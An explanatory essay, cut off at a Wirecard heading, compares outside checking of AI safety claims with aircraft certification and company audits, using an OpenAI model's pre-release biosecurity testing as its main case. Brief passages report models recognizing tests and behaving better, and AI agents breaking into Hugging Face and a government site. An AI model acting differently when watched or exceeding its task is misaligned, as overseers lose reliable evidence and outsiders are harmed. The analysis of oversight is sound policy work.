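# Third-party assurance of AI safety claims, compared with aviation, finance, food and consumer products

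## What third-party assurance is, and what AI safety claims rest on today

In third-party assurance, an organization that neither makes nor buys a product checks a claim about it, so that people who cannot check the claim themselves have good reason to believe or doubt it. Aircraft makers, listed companies, food producers and appliance makers have worked under versions of this arrangement for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers began using it much later, and most third-party assurance of AI still depends on private agreements between a developer and the outsiders it gives access to.

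OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. It also published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to Astra and a sibling model, GPT-6.2 Sol (quoted in thezvi's blog commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This is a safety claim, meaning a statement by a developer about the safety or security of its systems or practices that could turn out false. Who other than OpenAI has checked it?

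SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs (classifiers) around it as a further barrier. It gave SecureBio several variants, including one with the biological classifiers off, which let the testers see how well the model's own refusals worked alone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says this early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, unlike comparable early versions of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

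So at one point before release, one layer of the "strongest safeguards yet" was weaker than its predecessor, and an outsider caught it. But OpenAI's claim also covers hacking and unauthorized actions by the model itself, which SecureBio did not set out to test. Two other outsiders, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the firm Irregular, examined Astra's hacking skills. The results thezvi reports from them cover what the model can do, not whether the safeguards stop customers from using it to hack. Outsiders also disagreed about biological capability, where Sequitur Research found large improvements over the earlier model and SecureBio found both gains and losses.

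### Roles and kinds of checking

In any assurance arrangement, somebody makes a claim, somebody checks it, and somebody relies on the result. In the Astra case, OpenAI made the claim and SecureBio, the assessor, checked part of it. Those who rely on the result could not run the tests themselves. They might be a hospital that wants to buy access, an insurer asked to cover the hospital, or a legislator.

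In first-party checking, the maker does the checking, as when a restaurant logs its own fridge temperatures or OpenAI runs its own tests on Astra. In second-party checking, the buyer does it, as when a supermarket sends staff to inspect a supplier's plant. A bank that tries out a model before signing a contract is also doing second-party checking, though it usually sees only what any customer sees. In third-party checking, the assessor is neither the maker nor the buyer.

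The maker knows the most about the product and also has the most to lose from a bad result. A third party is useful to the extent that it has something like the maker's knowledge but little stake in the sale. Being a third party guarantees neither. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Each was a third party under the definition, but as a rival it was hardly disinterested. An assessor may also depend on the developer for money or for access to the next model.

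People use the words for the checking itself loosely, "audit" above all, and the differences matter for what a reader may conclude.

Testing measures how a thing behaves under set conditions. For example, a laboratory overcharges a vacuum cleaner's battery to see whether it catches fire. Inspection means examining a particular place or object on a particular day, as when a health officer opens a restaurant's fridge and reads the thermometer. In an audit, the assessor traces a statement or practice back to the evidence for it, as when an accountant matches a firm's reported sales against invoices and bank statements. Certification is a formal statement, issued after such work, that a product, plant or system meets stated criteria. The UL mark on a toaster, from the American testing organization Underwriters Laboratories, is one example. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor,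 such as the laboratory that tested the toaster, is competent and impartial. A separate body grants it after examining the assessor.

By these definitions, SecureBio tested Astra but did not audit OpenAI or certify anything. The distinction is easy to miss in sales material because some leading developers also hire conventional auditors to examine their ordinary computer security. Passing such an audit does not show whether the company's model will help somebody make a pathogen.

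### Who checks frontier AI

*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much of the testing of frontier models, those at or near the best current capability, still happens inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, is an example. Its chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) runs from page 20 to page 43, and the outside evaluations, by UK AISI and the research organization Apollo Research, start on page 41. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but the developer's own work makes up most of the evidence.

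Some outside evaluators are government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their access to models depends on cooperation from companies and sometimes on politics. In October 2026, the US government dropped its request that American developers not give UK AISI new models before release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Other evaluators are small nonprofits and firms: SecureBio, Apollo Research, Irregular, Transluce, and METR, which studies how far AI systems can act on their own. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide.

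Demand for their work rose in 2026 because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a wave of similar admissions followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

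### Does AI get less outside scrutiny than other things people rely on?

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote outside audits of AI developers and published a paper with more than 30 co-authors on how such audits could work. The paper includes a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and his co-authors claim that AI gets less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food. Brundage gives the example of a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested against strict standards before anyone plugs it in (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

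The claim bundles several comparisons, and it is stronger on some than on others.

A listed company must by law have an outside auditor examine its accounts, but NPR found no law that mandates third-party evaluation of frontier AI. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to bringing in outside evaluators where they can find qualified ones, but signing is voluntary. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

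Brundage told Kahn that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." For example, OpenAI reports that Astra reaches "High" for biological risk and "Critical" for hacking, using thresholds from its own framework. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with standards that the company did not write.

Certifying an aircraft takes many months at the least, but outside assessors of AI have had far less time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio got four, according to a SecureBio disclosure that NPR describes. SecureBio made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, which advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the time from first access to the final report was longer, at 15 working days, but still under 20. Mother Jones, whose parent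 company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach initially got two days on site and eventually six.

Access has changed more than any other dimension since Brundage and his co-authors wrote. At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators could do little more than send a model prompts and read the replies. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. It said they would see material such as source code and training data where an evaluation needs it, but how much they will actually see is disputed.

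Another difference is that engineers can tell whether a battery is likely to burn, but nobody, including the developers, has an equally reliable way to tell how an AI agent will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions that hold much beyond the specific settings of a test. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Better institutions alone would not solve these two problems, because even an assessor with unlimited time and access would face them. The tests are still useful. SecureBio's finding led to a fix within weeks, and Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of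 some long-term goal.

The older regimes are less solid than the comparison suggests. Many consumer products are never checked by a third party. In the European Union, manufacturers of most product types may declare that their own goods comply, provided that they test them, keep the technical file and accept legal responsibility. Only riskier products need an outside assessor. Compared with an EU kettle, AI therefore lacks enforcement more than it lacks an outside check, since authorities can take the kettle off the market if the maker's declaration is false. Company audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the US regulator had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification.

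The public sometimes learns more about the safety testing of an AI model than about that of a consumer product. SecureBio published the dates it had access, the weakness it found and what OpenAI did about it, while a shopper who sees a safety mark learns only that the product passed.

In other industries, strict rules often followed disasters. American law required approval of new medicines before sale only after a toxic remedy killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation rules tightened after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and rules for company auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Early aircraft certification is a partial exception, because industry leaders asked for federal rules in the 1920s, believing that frightened customers would not fly. Compared with these industries at a similar age, AI does not look especially neglected. Brundage's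 reply, in effect, is that AI should not wait for a disaster. That is a reasonable argument for building the institutions early. On this argument, though, the comparison with today's vacuum cleaner sets a target and does not show that AI has fallen behind a normal schedule.

### Six questions to ask of any check

An outside check can be worth little. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Six questions help to tell a good arrangement from a poor one, both in AI and in the four older industries.

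1. Who sets the criteria? A company that writes its own standard can meet it and still be unsafe.
2. Who picks the assessor? In frontier AI it is usually the developer, which can also decline to invite the same assessor back.
3. Who pays? AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any payment that depends on the findings. Subtler ties remain. METR takes no fees from AI companies but has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms.
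4. What does the assessor see? SecureBio could find the weak inner layer only because OpenAI supplied a variant with the outer one off.
5. What does the public learn? OpenAI's embedded assessors may publish their findings after the company has removed confidential material, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so the answer depends partly on who decides what counts as confidential.
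6. Who checks the assessor? In the United States a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI assessors who follow AEF-1 disclose their own working conditions and conflicts of interest, and they do so voluntarily.

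## How an aircraft design is approved and watched in service

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new airliner must first get the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve its design. This approval, called a type certificate, covers the design and not any single aircraft. A manufacturer such as Boeing cannot choose a more lenient assessor, and it did not write the rules that the FAA applies. But the company does most of the checking itself, and some of its employees sign off results on the FAA's behalf.

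### From application to type certificate

*Type Certification* (2023), the FAA's manual for its staff, describes the process. A maker applies with a description of the aircraft and a plan for getting it certified. The plan sets out the rules the maker thinks apply, the evidence it will offer for each, the parts it will test and a schedule.

The FAA and the maker then settle the certification basis, which lists the rules, and the version of each, that the design must meet. The application date normally determines the versions. After that, the FAA adds new policy only to deal with an unsafe feature that it has already ordered changed on other projects. The maker therefore knows the requirements early, and anyone else can look them up because the certification basis is public.

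When a design has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes extra rules for that project, called special conditions, and usually publishes them for comment first. For example, when makers of small airplanes began using composites for the main structure in the 1980s, the FAA relied on special conditions until it added composite standards to the general rules in 1993. Special conditions must match the level of safety in the existing rules, so the FAA cannot use them to require a higher one. They are probably the part of the process that AI regulators could copy most easily, though they depend on having rules that already cover the ordinary features.

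For each rule, the maker and the FAA also agree on a means of compliance, the evidence that will count, which may be a ground test, a flight test, a calculation or a comparison with an earlier design. Before a test, the maker writes a step-by-step procedure with pass and fail criteria, and the FAA approves it. Inspectors check that the test article matches the drawings, since a good result for a specially made part would prove little about the parts the factory will make.

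The manual distinguishes showing compliance from finding it. The maker shows compliance by running the tests and explaining in reports how the results satisfy each rule. The FAA finds compliance by examining those reports, repeating some of the maker's flight tests and deciding whether the design complies. It must also be satisfied that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, even if the design meets every listed rule.

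### From the factory into service

The maker also needs a production certificate, because a factory can build a good design badly. To get one, it must show the FAA that it has an adequate quality system. Each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Even an established maker faces new checks when it expands. Boeing, for example, must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from its new 737 North Line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

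Makers and airlines must report certain failures to the FAA once the aircraft is in service. If the agency concludes that an unsafe condition probably exists in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft, change how crews fly them, or ground them. An operator that does not comply may not legally fly the aircraft, even though its design has a type certificate.

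### Ranking failures by severity

Because engineers cannot examine every possible fault with equal care, they list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and rank each failure by the severity of its effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the severity grades and probabilities in the table below. The software levels come from DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts.

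| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour, roughly | DO-178C level | Software objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
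| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

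So the number is based on round guesses. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but the FAA does not treat the number as sufficient. A maker cannot rely on a calculation if experience shows that the failure happens. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the maker calculates it to be.

Software does not wear out. A bug produces the same wrong result whenever the conditions for it arise, so engineers cannot give software a failure rate as they would a pump. DO-178C instead sets objectives for how a company develops and checks the code, such as tracing it back to stated requirements. These objectives become more demanding as the possible effects of a failure become more severe. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program, and at level A they must also show that each condition in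 a decision can change the outcome by itself.

For some objectives, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do the checking. That person may work for the same company, so this independence is much weaker than third-party assurance.

The ranking determines how much evidence the maker must provide. If a failure is ranked too low, everyone can follow the procedure correctly and still do too little work.

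### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Could a maker skip all this and simply fly the aircraft until everyone is satisfied? A short calculation shows why not.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

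(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

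Flight hours alone can support a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours only after three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours, with no design change that might affect the result. Boeing flew the 737 MAX 10 for a little over 2,000 hours before the FAA certified it in October 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*. Without a catastrophic failure, 2,000 hours alone support a rate below about 1.5 per 1,000 hours, which is 1.5 million times the target rate.

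The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. If a model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for requests drawn in the same way, so the claim doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a request that works.

Aviation gets around the limit by testing parts and reasoning about the whole. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, either of which is enough to fly it, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. Supporting that figure takes 300,000 hours of running without a failure, which 100 pumps on test benches can complete in about four months. If the pumps fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives a one in 10 billion chance that both fail in the same hour. People can test each pump's failure rate, although nobody has observed the combined rate.

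Safety then depends on the two pumps failing independently. If one pump failure in a thousand has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as contaminated fluid, the aircraft loses both about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit. Makers therefore have to look for shared causes, including neighboring equipment, bird strikes, burst tires and maintenance errors. They must also eliminate significant hidden faults where practical, because a backup that has already failed unnoticed can't take over when the main system fails.

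Analysis, redundancy and controlled development together make a much stronger case for an aircraft's safety than flight hours could, but that case depends on engineers knowing how the parts fail. Two AI safeguards that each miss one attack in a hundred will together miss more than one in 10,000 if the same trick gets past both.

### Why the maker's employees make findings for the FAA

The FAA reviews only part of the evidence on a new airliner because, according to its own manual, heavy workloads limit staff to "a small fraction of the whole". People authorized to act for the agency make most of the remaining findings. Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which these people work in a unit within the company. Boeing pays them, but they represent the FAA when they make a finding.

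The FAA reserves some decisions for itself, such as special conditions and unusual or safety-critical findings. It sorts the decisions it delegates into those it will accept without review and those it may review. Staff tell the maker which findings the FAA has reserved, but not which delegated ones they plan to review, so the maker cannot be careful only with the work it expects the FAA to read.

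Delegation makes practical sense. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Boeing's engineers also know the design better than any outsider could. Giving all their certification work to government staff would be slow and expensive, and might produce worse findings if the FAA could not hire people with the same experience. Delegation also lets FAA engineers concentrate on the most dangerous parts.

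The objection to delegation is that an employee has to tell their employer's regulator about a problem that may cost the employer a lot of money. Delegation works only if the employee can report the problem safely and the FAA understands enough to choose the right findings to keep for itself.

### The 737 MAX

Neither condition held reliably on the 737 MAX. Boeing developed it as an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in the 1960s. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, but it used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. Before both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it.

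Boeing had ranked an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" and assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem, according to the Indonesian investigation of the first crash. That ranking meant Boeing did not have to design MCAS to withstand the failure of a single sensor. The investigators found that the assumption about pilots was wrong. The false sensor reading also set off several other warnings at once, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

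The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, shows that Boeing had contrary evidence. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

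Boeing later made MCAS several times stronger. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the expanded system. So the FAA had delegated work without understanding how important it was, partly because Boeing had not told it.

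Monitoring in service failed as well. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. In a December risk analysis, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

### What the 2020 law changed

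Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Makers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each member of an ODA unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. The agency may not delegate findings on new critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA also rewrote its guidance on safety assessments to ask makers to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly.

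These changes address the specific failures in the MCAS case. The first airliner to have gone through the full new requirements, the 737 MAX 10, was certified almost six years after the law passed, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*. The FAA required an enhanced system for measuring the angle of the airflow, and Boeing plans to introduce it on the other MAX models. It is too early to judge the law by its results in service.

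### The door plug, and where delegation stands in 2026

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that four bolts that should have held the panel were missing and that the design was not to blame. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, but nobody made the required record of the removal, so nothing prompted an inspection after the panel was closed. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also faulted the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in how Boeing recorded such work.

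Type certification could not have prevented this accident, however well the FAA had examined the design. The accident happened because the factory did not build what the FAA had approved, and the checks meant to catch the error relied on paperwork that did not exist.

The FAA grounded the affected aircraft and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, 2025). It also sought $3.1 million in fines over alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). A single 737 sells for many times that amount, so the cap was a far stronger sanction than the fines.

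FAA inspectors had signed the airworthiness certificates for every new 737 MAX since 2019 and every new 787 since 2022, but in August 2023 the agency tried to hand this work back to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no objective criteria for doing so and based its 787 decision on only three inspections. The door-plug accident then interrupted the handover.

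The second attempt had better evidence. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) says the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings over eight months. On July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Comparing inspections this way is a sensible test of a delegate, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. They may be less careful once the comparison ends, so continued spot checks matter.

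Boeing's wider authorization runs for three years from May 2025. The inspector general is examining how the FAA supervises Boeing, other aircraft makers and their suppliers, according to airliners.de (*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

### Accident investigators and protected reports

The NTSB could criticize the FAA over the door plug because it is independent of both the FAA and the Transportation Department. This separation matters because a regulator that investigates a crash may have to examine its own approval of the aircraft. The NTSB cannot write rules or impose fines. It establishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, to which the Transportation Department must respond publicly.

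Investigators still need the manufacturer's knowledge, so the NTSB invites technical staff from the manufacturer and the airline. It excludes their lawyers and keeps control of the investigation. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from the door-plug investigation after the company shared details with reporters without authorization. By contrast, the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI for their access.

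Investigations start after something has gone wrong, so aviation relies partly on people reporting their own mistakes to learn about near misses. The need for these reports became obvious in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA did not receive the warning.

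The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. If someone reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, as long as the event involved no crime or accident and the person has no recent violations on record.

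NASA publishes many of these reports in a public database. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use it to work out how often a mistake happens, but a handful of reports about the same confusing chart is enough reason to fix it. Airlines keep much of their other safety data confidential, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that some details of AI safety should stay confidential too.

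## How a company's accounts are audited

A listed company, unlike an aircraft maker, chooses and pays its own assessor, a private audit firm. Much of the law on auditing exists to keep that firm honest despite this arrangement.

### One audit from start to finish

A hypothetical toolmaker has shares on the New York Stock Exchange, yearly sales of $2 billion and a pre-tax profit of $200 million. Its managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor has to decide whether those accounts follow US accounting rules.

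Before accepting the work, the audit firm checks that it is independent of the toolmaker. Nobody on the audit team may own the toolmaker's shares, and the firm may not keep the toolmaker's books or design its financial systems. The lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years. The toolmaker's audit committee, a group of directors who do not manage the company, hires the auditor and must approve any other service in advance. Firms sometimes break these rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American auditors, inspects the large firm KPMG every year. In its *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), the most common independence problems concerned audit committee approval and financial or business relationships.

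The auditor then works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and plans to spend more time there than on low-risk items such as petty cash. Sales are a high risk because managers who are short of a target may record January's sales in December. Inventory is another because the value of unsold tools is partly a guess.

During planning, auditors also decide how large an error has to be before it matters. An error is material if it would probably change how a reasonable investor sees the company. Many auditors start from 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $10 million here, and use a lower limit for individual tests because small errors can add up. Even an error of $2 million may be material if it hides a crime or makes a loss look like a profit.

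An auditor can also misjudge whether errors are material by comparing them with the wrong base. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, proposed $51 million of corrections for 1997, which Enron declined to make. Andersen treated the sum as immaterial after comparing it with what it considered a normal year's profit. The uncorrected errors were almost half of the $105 million profit that Enron reported for 1997.

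The auditor next examines the internal controls, the routines a company uses to prevent and catch its own errors. The toolmaker's software, for example, pays a supplier only if the invoice matches an order and a delivery record. The auditor picks some past payments, checks that all three documents existed and agreed, and finds out who can override the software. If the controls work, the auditor can test fewer individual items. At larger listed companies in the United States, the auditor also gives a separate opinion on the controls.

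The auditor tests important balances directly, however good the controls look. It attends the yearly stock count and counts some of the items itself. It traces a sample of recorded sales back to delivery notes and customers' payments, which can expose sales that never happened. To find sales or debts that the company left out, it has to work in the other direction, from the documents to the ledger.

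Some evidence has to come from outside the company. The auditor writes to the toolmaker's banks to ask how much money they hold for it, and to some of its customers to ask how much they owe. The auditor must send these requests and receive the replies itself, because a bank letter that passes through the toolmaker's finance department could be forged. For financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, a new PCAOB standard requires auditors either to confirm cash this way or to get the information directly from the bank's records.

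Near the end of the audit, the chief executive and the finance chief sign a letter of written representations. In it they accept responsibility for the accounts and state that they have handed over all relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know of. The letter makes it harder for them to claim later that they were never asked. But the auditor can't use it in place of other evidence, because it is still the word of the people under examination. If they refuse to sign, the auditor normally can't give a clean opinion.

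A partner from outside the team reviews the main judgments, and the firm then signs one of four opinions.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The evidence is sufficient and the accounts follow the rules in all material respects | The accounts as a whole are probably reliable |
| Qualified | There is a material error or a gap in the evidence, but its effect is confined | The accounts are usable except for the matter described |
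| Adverse | Material errors run through the accounts | The accounts are unreliable |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect much of the accounts | The auditor vouches for nothing, though the accounts may be right |

Investors in American listed companies rarely see anything except a clean opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, generally rejects accounts that come with any other kind of opinion, so the company has to fix the problem first. Since almost every company gets a clean opinion, the auditor's additions to the report are more informative. The auditor may state "substantial doubt" that the company can stay in business for another year, and for most listed companies it must also describe the hardest judgments it had to make.

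### Reasonable and limited assurance

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. The auditor states the conclusion in positive form, as an opinion that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results.

The toolmaker's quarterly accounts get a cheaper check called a review. The auditor questions managers and looks for odd movements in the figures, but usually doesn't count stock or write to banks. A review gives limited assurance, and its conclusion is worded in the negative. In the international wording, the auditor states that "nothing has come to our attention" that causes the auditor to believe the accounts are materially wrong.

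A hurried reader may confuse limited assurance with reasonable assurance. The value of a negative statement such as "nothing has come to our attention" depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched, because an auditor who had barely looked could write it truthfully. Anyone relying on limited assurance therefore needs to know what the auditor did.

Auditors use similar wording in comfort letters, which they write for banks that help a company sell shares or bonds. According to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026), an auditor can state that nothing suggests a change in, for example, the company's debt only for a date less than 135 days after the end of the last period it audited or reviewed. In November 2026, the PCAOB proposed tying this limit to the company's next filing deadline instead.

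The level of assurance does not depend on whether the auditor's opinion is favorable. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion also has reasonable assurance, in this case that the accounts are wrong.

### How much testing is enough

Auditors plan their tests with a simple model. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material error:

audit risk = risk that a material error exists × risk that the auditor's tests miss it

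The risk that an error exists depends on how likely one is to arise and how likely the company's controls are to let it through. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance of a material error arising in the toolmaker's inventory, and a 50% chance that the controls miss it. The risk that the accounts contain one is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, then

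0.05 = 0.40 × risk that the tests miss it,

so the tests may miss at most 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5% of such errors. Out of 1,000 audits like this one, 400 sets of accounts would contain a material error. The tests would catch 350 of them and miss 50.

If the toolmaker's controls were useless, the risk of an error would be 80%, and the tests could have at most a 6.25% chance of missing it. Suppose that a material error would mean at least 3% of the inventory records were wrong. The chance that a random sample of n records includes none of the wrong ones is then at most about 0.97ⁿ, by the same reasoning that applies to flight hours without a failure. The auditor would need to check 69 records to reduce this chance to 12.5%, and 92 to reduce it to 6.25%.

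An investor wants to know how likely a clean opinion is to be wrong. If all 350 companies with detected errors correct them, all 1,000 companies get clean opinions and 50 of those opinions are wrong, which is 5%. If the 350 companies refuse, only 650 get clean opinions and the same 50 are wrong, which is nearly 8%.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. Nobody has measured the 40% for this toolmaker, and many auditors write "high" or "moderate" instead of a number. The model also relies on the auditor understanding the evidence, but auditors sometimes pick the right invoice and misread it.

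The model's biggest omission is deliberate deception. Honest mistakes don't move to avoid the auditor, but a manager who knows that the auditor never visits the small warehouses can record imaginary stock there. The manager can also override the controls and forge delivery notes, which increases all the risks at once. A larger sample does not help much, since 92 forged documents can match the ledger as well as 69. Auditing standards require auditors to look for fraud, for example by examining unusual late entries in the ledger, but the formula doesn't estimate how likely they are to find it. Brundage and colleagues include ruling out deception by AI developers in their highest assurance level, which they consider infeasible for now.

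### Enron: an auditor with a second job

Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $586 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen was also auditing arrangements that it had helped to design. A special committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on transactions with the partnerships and a related entity.

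Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. His removal is more direct evidence that Andersen gave in to its client than its large fees are, since fees alone don't prove it. A month before the removal, partners discussing whether to keep Enron as a client had noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

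In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The fine was only $500,000, but Andersen had to stop auditing listed companies, which put it out of business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

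### Wirecard: cash that nobody had checked at the bank

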